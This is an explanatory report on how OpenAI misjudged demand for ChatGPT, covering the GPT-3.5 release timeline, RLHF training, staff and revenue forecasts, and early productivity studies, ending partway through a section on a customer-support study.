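# How OpenAI misjudged the usefulness of the model behind ChatGPT

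## What did OpenAI release in November 2022, and how new was it?

ChatGPT is a chatbot. A person types a message on a web page, and a language model, a program that produces text, writes a reply. OpenAI, an artificial-intelligence company in San Francisco, opened it to the public on 30 November 2022. The company called it a "research preview", meaning a free, unfinished release meant to gather feedback, and its staff expected a modest audience. Within a week the chatbot had more than a million users, according to AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg*. The model that wrote the replies was closely related to models that software developers had been paying OpenAI to use for months. If most of the technology was already on sale, the company had had a long time to find out how much people would want it.

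### Base models, tuning and the API

OpenAI makes a language model like this one in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. A base model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it is a poor assistant because it continues whatever text it receives, including a request. Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team working on making models do what their users want, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If a user asks GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would follow such a line on a random web page.

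The second stage is fine-tuning, further training on a much smaller set of examples to change how the model behaves. The most important kind here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training moves the model towards the sort they prefer. InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, answered Leike's question by explaining that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

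OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that this tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data that went into the base model. OpenAI reasoned that so little training could hardly teach the model much that was new, and that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but users struggled to bring out through careful wording of their requests.

Before ChatGPT, people outside OpenAI used these models mainly through its API (application programming interface), a paid service that lets a developer's software send text to a model and get text back. The API came with the Playground, a web page where developers could try the models by hand. In November 2021, OpenAI removed the API's waiting list for developers in supported countries, and reported having tens of thousands of developers by then (OpenAI, 2021). In Sequoia's *OpenAI's Sam Altman on Building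 the 'Core AI Subscription' for Your Life*, Altman, the company's chief executive, recalled that people loved talking to GPT-3 in the Playground even though it was "terrible at chat".

### Which model was available when

Altman has also said that the model for ChatGPT was available in the API for about ten months before OpenAI built the chatbot. Leike told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that "the same basic models" had been available there for almost a year. OpenAI's release dates only partly support these accounts.

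| Date | Release | Base model | Distance from ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | about two years before |
| January 2021 | First InstructGPT models, in beta | GPT-3 | 22 months before |
| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the API's default | GPT-3 | 10 months before |
| 15 March 2022 | text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | 8½ months before |
| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | 2 days before |
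| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, on a free web page | GPT-3.5 | |
| 1 March 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model for developers | GPT-3.5 | 3 months after |

Counting back ten months from the launch leads almost to the day on which InstructGPT became the default. But OpenAI had made that InstructGPT from GPT-3, an older base than ChatGPT's. (Heaven describes the January 2022 model as a version of GPT-3.5, which contradicts OpenAI's own account.)

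OpenAI quietly released the newer base in March 2022. It presented text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 as the latest versions of GPT-3 and of Codex, its model for programming code, in a post about inserting and editing text (dated 15 March in the index of OpenAI's blog). The company did not tell the public that there was a GPT-3.5 series, or that these models belonged to it, until around the time of ChatGPT's launch. By then, developers had been using GPT-3.5 under the old name for more than eight months.

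So Altman's figure is about six weeks too long for the base model, but that is a minor error. The tuning is a bigger problem for the claim. In a footnote to the January 2022 announcement, OpenAI mentioned that the InstructGPT models in the API came from a "similar but slightly different" training method than the one in its paper. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that this meant neither text-davinci-001 nor text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model, although many users, including the post's writer, had assumed for months that they were. According to a reply that cites OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-002 was trained only to imitate answers that people had written and model answers that raters had given the top score.

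According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, text-davinci-003 was the first text-davinci model trained with the full RLHF process. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the human feedback for it. When ChatGPT launched, developers had had access to its base model for eight and a half months, but to an RLHF-tuned version of that base for only two days. OpenAI did not add the chat model to its API until March 2023, at a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI: Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*.

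### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, according to its launch post (OpenAI, 2022). AIwire identified the model as text-davinci-003, but OpenAI did not specify which one it used.

Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, using suggestions from a model to help them compose the replies. OpenAI mixed these conversations with its InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue, and trained the model to imitate the combined set. The launch post doesn't say how many new conversations there were. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports about 13,000 prompts for this step of InstructGPT's training, and a team of 40 contractors to do the labelling.

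OpenAI trained a working chatbot by imitation, and the trainers then talked to it. OpenAI randomly selected messages the model had written in those conversations, generated several alternatives to each, and asked trainers to rank them from best to worst.

The rankings served to fit a second model, the reward model. It reads a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a single number, a prediction of how well a human rater would like the reply. In InstructGPT's version of the method, the scores r of two replies A and B translate into a probability that a rater prefers A:

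P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a 2-point lead means A wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match people's rankings. InstructGPT's reward model was trained using about 33,000 prompts.

In the last step, the chatbot wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization adjusted the chatbot so that high-scoring replies became more likely. OpenAI ran the process several times.

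This procedure optimises a prediction of the raters' approval, and their preferences show in the product. Leike told Heaven that nobody had deliberately put in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI". It came up during training, and the raters ranked it highly.

### What was old and what was new

The base model, the method and much of the tuning data were old. Ouyang and colleagues had described the method early in 2022.

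The dialogue data was new. Conversation had been a minor use of the API. Chat made up 8.4% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for their reward model, while requests to generate text made up 45.6%. The chat page was also new. It let users correct the model or ask follow-up questions without knowing anything about prompts, though at launch it could not show past conversations. Access was free, and users did not have to sign up as developers.

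People at OpenAI have described the release similarly. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the team did not want to sell it as a fundamental advance because they had added conversational data and "tuned the training process a bit". He added that the conversational data turned out to have a large effect. John Schulman, a co-founder, said that the models' raw technical capabilities, as measured by standard benchmarks, did not differ substantially. In a podcast episode from OpenAI (2025), the participants remembered thinking that GPT-3.5 had been out for months and that they had only put an interface on it and reduced the need for prompting. Until just before the launch, they planned to call it "Chat with GPT-3.5".

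These accounts are all recollections by people explaining a success that had surprised them, but one comment came earlier. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022) quotes what Leike, OpenAI's alignment lead, said about text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, two days before the launch. He said the new model scored higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model. So at least one person at OpenAI already distinguished between what a model can do and how well people like its answers.

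### The purpose and limits that OpenAI stated

OpenAI said in the launch post that it was releasing ChatGPT to get users' feedback and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. It was particularly interested in harmful outputs that might occur in ordinary use, and it ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. It also called the release the latest step in its "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive models early and applying what it learns from each to the next. It made no claim about how much work the chatbot might save. Altman's own announcement was similarly plain and began "today we launched ChatGPT. try talking with it here", as Willison recalled on the chatbot's third anniversary.

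The post was frank about faults:

- ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong or nonsensical. OpenAI thought this hard to fix, because the reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check against, and because a model trained to be more cautious would decline questions it could answer.
- Small changes in wording could turn a claim of ignorance into a correct answer.
- It was wordy and repeated stock phrases, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.
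- Faced with an ambiguous question, it usually guessed at the meaning when it should have asked.
- It sometimes complied with harmful requests or showed bias, and OpenAI expected its content filter to make mistakes in both directions.

OpenAI also published a comparison with InstructGPT, in which a user asks about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT accepts the premise and replies that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT points out that Columbus died in 1506, then offers to imagine the visit anyway. OpenAI chose this single example, but it gives a fair idea of the improvement the company believed it had made, which was better conversational behavior and somewhat fewer falsehoods.

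### Capability, usefulness and adoption

Whether OpenAI misjudged its model depends on whether we mean the model's capability, usefulness or adoption. Capability is what the model can do when skilled people get the best performance out of it. Usefulness is how much it helps ordinary users with their tasks. Adoption is how many people use it, how often, and how long they keep using it.

Leike's Moon landing question shows how capability, usefulness and adoption differ. If an expert can get a good explanation for a six-year-old out of GPT-3, say by typing the opening of a children's book and letting the model continue, then GPT-3 has the capability. A parent who just types the question gets a ramble about gravity, so GPT-3 is of little use to that parent. InstructGPT, built on the same base, is much more useful to them. But if the only access to InstructGPT is through a page for software developers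 that the parent has never heard of, the parent won't adopt it, however good its answer would have been.

Ouyang and colleagues had labellers compare answers from InstructGPT and GPT-3 at the same size, 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the labellers preferred InstructGPT's 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions. The labellers even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

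Scale AI found something similar when it had the two GPT-3.5 models sort 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four labelled examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 scored slightly higher, at 91.6% against 87.2%. With no examples, which is how most people would ask, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than its predecessor and about matched that model's score with four examples. The sample is small and Scale AI had a stake in the newer model. Outsiders can no longer rerun the comparison through the API because OpenAI withdrew both models in January 2024, following the plan in its *GPT-4 API general availability*.

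Neither experiment measures usefulness directly. The labellers who compared answers were not the people who needed them, and the prompts in the InstructGPT study came mostly from people already experimenting in the Playground. User counts are an even less direct measure. A million users in a week shows adoption, but the count would be the same whether people wanted help with their work or were trying ChatGPT for fun, for example by asking for a rap about quantum theory.

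## What did OpenAI expect, and how wrong were the forecasts?

Before the launch, people at OpenAI guessed how many users ChatGPT would get. Journalists later collected several of these guesses, and most were too low by a factor of 10 to 100. OpenAI also underestimated its revenue, though by a smaller factor. Some of its leaders expected the excitement to pass within weeks.

### How OpenAI decided to launch

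A team at OpenAI began building the chatbot early in 2022 to improve the company's language models through reinforcement learning, which needs the constant feedback that conversation supplies, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). Testers were less enthusiastic than OpenAI had hoped, so the company turned to chatbots for professionals in particular fields. The team also debated building a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, while Schulman argued for keeping the chatbot general, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*.

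Kahn found that OpenAI lacked the right data to train the specialist bots. The bots also failed to catch on inside the company, according to a February 2023 Forbes article quoted by Willison (2025). In November OpenAI went back to the general chatbot. Forbes attributed this partly to Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose popularity had set off a rush of interest in AI products. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the decision to Kahn as almost a Hail Mary, a desperate last attempt, and said he had doubted it would work.

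OpenAI had finished training a better model, GPT-4, in August 2022 and planned to release it early in 2023, along with a chatbot. Many employees wanted to wait for it. Those who didn't want to wait have given various reasons. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (New York Times, 2023, reprinted in Khaleej Times) reports that some executives feared a rival would upstage them by releasing a chatbot first, and thought feedback on the old model would help improve the new one.

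Altman gave another reason in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025). He thought that releasing GPT-4 and the chat page together would make the public feel as if a machine had passed the Turing test, meaning that it could converse like a person. He preferred to release them separately so that the shock came in two steps. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman recalled wanting OpenAI to practice running a language model for the public before GPT-4 came out. Kahn pointed out that OpenAI was also raising a large sum from investors, though the company called the timing a coincidence.

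A launch to fifty thousand people would have served nearly all of these purposes.

Accounts differ on who decided to release the chatbot, and when. The New York Times reported that top executives had changed their minds and that staff got the order in mid-November, thirteen days before the launch. Fedus and Christina Kim, another researcher on the project, told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote, with Altman on his side, and made the final call two weeks before the end of November. Altman said most people opposed releasing the chatbot and he finally said "Let's do it". He thought this happened shortly after Thanksgiving, which fell on 24 November. An Atlantic article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* also reported that Altman pressed ahead, while some employees worried that the company was rushing out an unfinished product.

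The earlier date has better support. The New York Times published its account about two months after the events and drew on several employees, whereas Altman spoke more than two years later and said he was unsure. The team also remembers cancelling its Thanksgiving plans to get the chatbot ready, which makes sense only if the order came before the holiday. Altman recalled returning from a trip to find the launch set for the next day, and rejecting the name "Chat with GPT-3.5" on the spot. That sounds like a final approval at the end of the month, which he may have confused with the original decision.

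It is harder to establish who made the decision. A co-founder who argues for a release and a chief executive who approves it can both honestly remember making the decision, and colleagues tend to credit whichever one they worked with.

Most of the system existed by mid-November. The team spent much of the remaining two weeks on red teaming, deliberately attacking the model to find out how it could be made to misbehave. OpenAI told its staff not to present the release as a product launch. The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), quoted in Willison (2023), reports that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the release.

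### The guesses

OpenAI employees guessed in a company Slack poll how many users ChatGPT would have. The Verge reported that most answers ran from 10,000 to 50,000. When someone suggested a million, others called it wildly optimistic. The Verge did not specify what period the poll covered.

The Atlantic describes a betting pool on how many people would use the tool in its first week. One employee told the magazine that the highest guess was 100,000. In The Verge's account of the poll, somebody mentioned a million. The betting pool and the poll may have been separate events, or the person who mentioned a million may never have bet on it. Otherwise, the two accounts conflict.

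When Brockman hosted drinks for the team on 29 November, he predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a December 2023 New York Times article by Weise, Metz and colleagues, quoted on the blog New Savanna. He was forecasting attention on social media, which can't be converted into a number of users. It does show that OpenAI's president did not expect the chatbot to reach far beyond people who already followed AI.

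Kim told The Verge that some of the team expected the public to respond with either total indifference or active contempt. Meta had recently released two AI systems that went badly, and staff who used GPT-4 every day thought a chatbot built on older technology might seem boring.

A few people expected more. Schulman told Heaven that he had expected people to find ChatGPT intuitive and had thought it would gain a following, but he had not foreseen mainstream popularity. Fedus thought any general-purpose chatbot was unlikely to succeed because so many had failed, but the private trial had given the team some confidence that people might enjoy this one. Neither gave a numerical forecast.

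On 12 January 2023, Altman told an audience of investors and journalists that he would have expected "maybe one order of magnitude less of everything", or a tenth of what happened. In 2025 he told Stratechery that he had thought ChatGPT would do well, while many colleagues expected a flop. He saw a reason to build a chat product in how much time young people spend texting.

All of these optimistic statements were made after ChatGPT succeeded. The only earlier hint of optimism is in Altman's launch-day announcement, which Willison reprinted. Altman wrote that he thought language interfaces were "going to be a big deal". But he was describing how computing would develop over the years, and in the same thread he called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations.

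### How many people came

ChatGPT's site crashed within hours of launch, when users in Japan overloaded it while the researchers in San Francisco slept. Five days after launch, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users. That figure counted sign-ups (Fortune, 9 December 2022), so it included people who never came back.

The figure of one million users comes from tweets by OpenAI executives. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Korzekwa, 2023) traced it to a tweet by Altman and found no other source, while The Atlantic's article cited one by Brockman. Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, saw no strong reason to doubt Altman's number, but noted that it was imprecise and that Altman had a product to promote. Altman's later behaviour suggests that he wasn't trying to exaggerate. In December, Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had reached 2 million users. Altman asked him to delete the tweet because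 he thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth, according to two people who saw the exchange and spoke to The New York Times.

In early February 2023, two very different estimates of ChatGPT's users in its first two months appeared. The New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the numbers, reported more than 30 million users and roughly 5 million visits a day. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported that the investment bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly users for January and an average of 13 million unique visitors a day. UBS used data from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic from outside. Further UBS figures, published by the Washington think tank ITIF (2023), put ChatGPT at 57 million users by the end of December.

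Part of the gap may come from what each source counted. Similarweb tries to measure everyone who loads a page, and in January many of those people would have seen a notice that ChatGPT was at capacity. Some would have left without opening an account, and an internal OpenAI count would probably leave them out.

But differences in definition probably don't explain the whole gap. One person can visit a site several times in a day, so there should be at least as many visits as visitors. Yet the outside estimate was 13 million visitors, while the insiders reported only 5 million visits. Unless the insiders were counting visits unusually narrowly, the outside estimate was too high. In February, Willison (2023) also thought the 30 million figure was much more reliable, because Similarweb bases its estimates partly on data from browser extensions, which only some people install. Korzekwa provisionally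 accepted the 100 million figure but mentioned claims that it was an overestimate.

The higher number still became the more common one, and news outlets repeated it for years. The New York Times itself used it in December 2023, although a year later The Verge still used 30 million. Which number is right makes little difference to judging the forecasts, because both are hundreds of times larger than most of the guesses in the Slack poll.

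OpenAI later began to publish weekly figures, which are more demanding than sign-ups because they leave out people who have stopped using the product:

| Date | Weekly users | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 300 million | The Verge |
| August 2025 | 700 million | an interview with Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT |
| November 2025 | 800 million | Willison |
| June 2026 | more than 900 million | leaked financial documents and company statements |
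| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* |

The August 2025 figure is from Heath's *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, and Quartz reported the June 2026 figure. Willison described the 800 million as monthly users, but OpenAI had reported them as weekly users. The last figure covers all of OpenAI's users, so it may include some who don't use ChatGPT.

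### The size of the error

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The error of a forecast in orders of magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the outcome divided by the forecast:

error = log₁₀(outcome / forecast)

A forecast that is ten times too low has an error of 1, and one that is a hundred times too low has an error of 2. The low end of the Slack poll was 10,000 and the actual figure was 1,000,000, so its error is 2.

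No one has reported the poll's time window, so the table gives two results for it, one assuming employees meant the first days and the other assuming they meant the first two months. The two-month column uses the lower outcome of 30 million. Using the outside estimate of 100 million instead would add about half an order of magnitude to each entry in that column.

| Forecast | Period stated | Error against 1 million in five days | Error against 30 million in two months |
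|---|---|---|---|
| Slack poll, low end of most guesses: 10,000 | none reported | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Slack poll, high end of most guesses: 50,000 | none reported | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Slack poll, the "wildly optimistic" suggestion: 1 million | none reported | 0 | 1.5 |
| Betting pool, highest guess: 100,000 | first week | at least 1.0 | does not apply |
| Altman, looking back: a tenth of what happened | none | 1.0 | 1.0 |
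| Schulman: "a following" | none | no number given | no number given |
| Brockman: one thread with 5,000 likes | launch | not comparable | not comparable |

The employees polled were probably thinking of a short period, because The Verge's account moves straight from the poll to the shock of launch day. If so, most of them guessed too low by a factor of 20 to 100. The best bet in the pool was too low by a factor of at least ten, since ChatGPT reached a million users two days before the week was over.

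Altman's error is 1 by definition, because he stated his expectation as a fraction of the result. A tenth of a million is 100,000, the same as the highest bet in the pool. If he remembered correctly, he was about as optimistic as the most optimistic employees who bet.

These guesses were much too low, but they still allowed for a successful launch. In Korzekwa's table of growth figures for other services, Facebook took 331 days to reach a million users and Instagram took 61. At a steady pace, that works out at about 15,000 users in the first five days for Facebook and 80,000 for Instagram. Growth usually starts more slowly than that, so both services probably had fewer. Someone who guessed 50,000 for ChatGPT, a free demo with no advertising from a company that most people had never heard of, was therefore expecting a start comparable to that of some of the most successful consumer products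 ever made.

At least one earlier product, the mobile game Pokémon GO, grew faster than ChatGPT, even by the outside estimate. It reached 100 million downloads in 27 days in 2016, so the widespread claim that ChatGPT set a record is false, as Korzekwa pointed out. But the game had months of publicity before its release, while Korzekwa found no news articles about ChatGPT from before its launch, so an employee looking for comparable cases would have had little reason to pick Pokémon GO.

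### The revenue forecast

OpenAI's financial forecast was more serious than the Slack poll, because the company showed it to potential investors. *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* (Dastin, Hu and Dave, 2022) cites three people briefed on a recent pitch, who said OpenAI expected revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. This was already ambitious, since OpenAI's 2022 revenue was $28 million, according to *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month* (Taylor, 2023). Revenue would have to grow about sevenfold in 2023 and fivefold in 2024.

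For 2023, only partial revenue figures are available to compare with the forecast. OpenAI was earning around $80 million a month by August of that year, Taylor wrote, citing the technology publication The Information. Even without further growth, the last four months would have brought in about $320 million, more than the forecast for the whole year.

Two more revenue figures allow a rough estimate of the 2023 total. Fortune (2024) reported monthly revenue of $300 million in August 2024, up 1,700% since the start of 2023, which implies about $17 million a month then. The Statesman's *Why OpenAI is losing billions while planning the world's biggest IPO* reports that revenue was running at roughly $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, or $167 million a month. Linear interpolation between the monthly figures for January, August and December 2023 gives a total of about $900 million for the year.

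OpenAI's revenue is better documented for the later years. It was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to financial documents that TechSpot described in June 2026.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome divided by forecast | Error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $200 million | about $900 million (estimate) | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $3.7 billion | 3.7 | 0.6 |
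| 2025 | $10 billion | $13.07 billion | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The 2025 forecast is an internal target that Quartz reported. OpenAI presumably set it much later than the other two, when it could already see ChatGPT's sales, so it is not surprising that it was more accurate.

The errors for 2023 and 2024 are smaller than those in the Slack poll, but their meaning depends on when OpenAI made the forecast. If it made the forecast before 30 November 2022, it was predicting sales of its API and other products at a time when it had no hit chatbot. A later forecast would mean that OpenAI already knew millions of people wanted ChatGPT and still underestimated what they and their employers would pay.

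The evidence is mixed on whether the forecasts predate ChatGPT's launch. Dastin and colleagues published their report on 15 December, two weeks after the launch, and called the pitch recent without dating it. OpenAI had also tried to raise money earlier in 2022, and some large venture-capital firms had turned it down. But in January 2023 Kahn saw documents with the same two forecasts, and he wrote that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to draw in the customers. That link suggests a date after the launch, though it could be Kahn's own explanation of older figures. The documents still gave 2022 revenue as a projection, so OpenAI probably prepared them before the year ended. That could have been in the weeks before the launch or the month after it.

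The breakdown of OpenAI's expected 2024 revenue also hints that the forecast left out most of what ChatGPT would earn. Documents seen by the New York Times, and summarised by Fortune in September 2024, projected $3.7 billion for the year, with $2.7 billion from ChatGPT and $1 billion from everything else. That $1 billion is almost exactly what OpenAI had once forecast for the whole company. The match could be a coincidence, and ChatGPT's fame surely helped sell the API too, but it is what one would expect if OpenAI had judged its existing business well and had not planned for a mass-market subscription.

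OpenAI doesn't seem to have had a plan to make money from ChatGPT at launch. Alan Cowen, the head of the startup Hume AI, told Dastin and colleagues in December 2022 that he didn't think OpenAI had meant to make a business out of ChatGPT, and that it was considering how to charge for it only because usage had grown so quickly. Altman said the same month that OpenAI would have to make money from the chatbot "somehow at some point", because the computing costs were "eye-watering". The company announced a $20 monthly subscription at the start of February 2023.

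### The expectation that interest would fade

The people who guessed at user numbers in November had no data on public use. Within days of the launch they had plenty, but some of them also wrongly predicted that the users would soon leave.

On OpenAI's podcast in 2025, Turley described ChatGPT's first four days. On the first day he wondered whether the dashboard was broken. On the second he thought Japanese Reddit users had discovered ChatGPT and the surge might be local. On the third he accepted that it was going viral but was sure it would "die off". By the fourth he believed it would change the world.

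Altman apparently took longer to be convinced. Andrew Mayne, the podcast's host, who had attended a meeting about the release, remembered Altman telling staff at the company's Christmas party several weeks after the launch that it had been exciting to watch, but that the internet was the internet and interest would die down. Mayne thought everyone there felt the same way. That is hard to reconcile with Turley's story, unless Turley had kept his conviction to himself or now remembers reaching it earlier than he did.

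Some of Altman's public statements at the time fit the account of the party. At the January event he called such technologies "impressive but not robust" and said that people are amazed by the first demonstration but notice the weaknesses after they have seen it a hundred times. Someone who believed this about his own product would expect many users to stop using it. But Altman had other reasons to play ChatGPT down. Two people familiar with his views told The New York Times that he worried about a regulatory backlash and about inflated expectations for OpenAI's next models. His modest public statements are therefore weak evidence of what he predicted.

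When the site was overloaded over the winter break, OpenAI showed visitors a page with a humorous poem, written by a model, saying that ChatGPT was down. Turley said that this got the team through the holidays, and that when they returned they saw they could not go on like that. The decision not to work through the break may suggest that OpenAI was not yet certain demand would last, though the staff had also just lost their Thanksgiving and were exhausted. By February OpenAI was selling subscriptions, which suggests that it no longer expected the interest to disappear.

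This second mistake is in some ways more revealing than the first. Before the launch, employees had to imagine how strangers would react to a chatbot. By Christmas they could see which users returned and how often, yet the chief executive, if Mayne's memory is right, still thought ChatGPT was a fad. He needed to know whether people were finding lasting uses for it, which sign-ups could not show. Brockman told Forbes that before the release nobody at OpenAI had thought "This is really useful". If that was still the general opinion in December, it was mistaken, but it made expecting a fad reasonable.

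### How far the recollections can be trusted

Almost everything known about these forecasts comes from people who recalled them after ChatGPT had succeeded. No one has published the Slack poll or records of the betting pool. The Verge reported the poll two years after the launch. The Atlantic reported the pool after one year, relying on a single unnamed employee, and Brockman himself told reporters about his guess of 5,000 likes.

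Altman said in 2025 that he had thought ChatGPT would do well. He may be exaggerating his foresight, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. But he said something similar in January 2023, when he recalled expecting a tenth of the actual response, so he did not invent his optimism years later. Most of his colleagues have recalled being wrong, which is the opposite of what this bias would produce.

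The story of total surprise might have been exaggerated for other reasons, though. It is a good story, and it became part of the company's folklore. Employees even had "low-key research preview" printed on laptop stickers. Executives who say that nobody could have known are also excusing themselves. Critics accused OpenAI of recklessness, and a company that had no idea millions would come is easier to forgive for outages and for falsehoods that reached a large public.

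The details have shifted over time, and Turley remarked that everyone remembers those days slightly differently. Fedus could not recall the exact results of the private trial when The Verge asked him. The Verge describes the testers as about 50 friends and relatives, while Brockman remembered about 200 people whom OpenAI paid, though these may have been separate groups. Brockman described the launch in January 2023 as a last attempt after other projects had failed, but in 2026 he described it as a rehearsal for GPT-4. Both explanations could have been true for different people, but the second makes the decision sound much more deliberate.

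The witnesses have, however, consistently described the response to ChatGPT as unexpected. Brockman admitted to doubts within two months of the launch, and in 2026 he still called his belief that people would not love GPT-3.5 a "prediction error". Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called the response "definitely surprising" in January 2023, and Leike told Heaven that March that the team still did not understand what was driving it. Several of these people have since left for competitors and have no need to protect a shared story. Exact numbers such as the 100,000 deserve less confidence than the conclusion that the forecasts were too low.

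The best evidence of what OpenAI expected is how it prepared for the launch. It released ChatGPT just before the holidays, which Turley said he would certainly not have done if he had known it would be a big deal. He had planned to come back after the break and see what people wanted from an assistant. The login system could not handle the traffic, and the company ran out of processors and database connections. The team had only two weeks to prepare, which explains some of this. But Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's researchers already had more efficient code for running the model, and that the company moved that code onto the public site only after the users had arrived.

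## Did ChatGPT help its users, or was it only popular?

OpenAI's staff greatly underestimated how many people would try ChatGPT, but that doesn't prove they misjudged how much the model would help those people. Korzekwa pointed out that Pokémon GO spread faster than ChatGPT, and its rapid spread doesn't show that the game was useful. People who have never used a chatbot can't know whether it will be useful to them, so almost all first-time visitors are just trying it out. Better evidence of usefulness is whether people get more done with the chatbot and whether they come back to it.

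### A trial of ChatGPT on office writing

The closest test of the original product began eight weeks after the launch. Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals through an online survey platform for *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, 2023). They were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, managers and human-resources staff. Each did two writing tasks from their own field, such as a press release or a delicate email, designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 for quality.

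Everyone did the first task without being offered help. Then a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, received some guidance, and could use it on the second task if they wished. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Three experienced professionals from the writer's occupation graded each piece without knowing which group it came from.

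The comparison group averaged 27 minutes on the second task. The group offered ChatGPT took 11 minutes (about 40%) less, and its grades were 18% higher. These figures probably understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because a fifth of the people offered it did not use it, and 10–20% of the comparison group used it anyway.

The time saving is better established than the gain in quality. Noy and Zhang made a fifth of the participants spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, to see whether ChatGPT improved the writing when everyone spent the same time. Grades rose by a similar amount, but the difference was not statistically significant in this smaller group.

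Weaker writers gained the most. In the comparison group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.41). With ChatGPT the correlation fell to 0.14, mainly because most people handed in roughly what the model gave them. A third submitted its first answer unedited. Those who edited usually spent only a few minutes on it, and longer editing did not raise their grades. The graders also marked raw ChatGPT text, which scored as well as the participants' submissions. These results are good evidence that ChatGPT was useful and not just capable, because 68% of the participants had never used it before and beginners benefited at once, without any skill in prompting.

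Noy and Zhang then asked the participants whether they had used ChatGPT in their actual jobs during the past week.

| Time of survey | Group given ChatGPT in the trial | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks later | 34% | 18% |
| Two months later | 42% | 27% |

Because chance decided who was in which group, the gap must come from the trial itself. A single session with ChatGPT led about one in six people to use it at work who otherwise would not have, and the gap was nearly as large after two months. The trial had also made people more excited and more worried about AI, but those feelings had gone by the first follow-up. If novelty had been driving the use, it should have faded along with the excitement. (GPT-4 reached paying subscribers in March 2023, so a few people may have been using a better model by the second survey.)

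However, users rated ChatGPT less useful for their jobs (3.66 out of 5) than for the experimental task (4.4). Most of those who weren't using it had reasons other than finding it unhelpful. Roughly a third of non-users didn't know about it or had no account, and others worked where it was forbidden or found it unavailable during the day. About a third said it was no use to them, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

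Noy and Zhang acknowledged that they had chosen tasks that suited ChatGPT unusually well. The tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic prose, required no precise facts, and could be described completely in a short prompt. Participants also had a direct financial reason to finish fast, which most salaried employees don't have.

### An older model in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) found gains from a model two years older than ChatGPT. The paper studied a company that sells business software to small American firms and whose support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer questions by text chat. An outside supplier provided an assistant based on GPT-3. It followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

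The company introduced the assistant mainly between the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021. Trainers could take only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got it in different months. This let the researchers compare how each agent's performance changed with how it changed among colleagues who were still waiting. They estimated the equation

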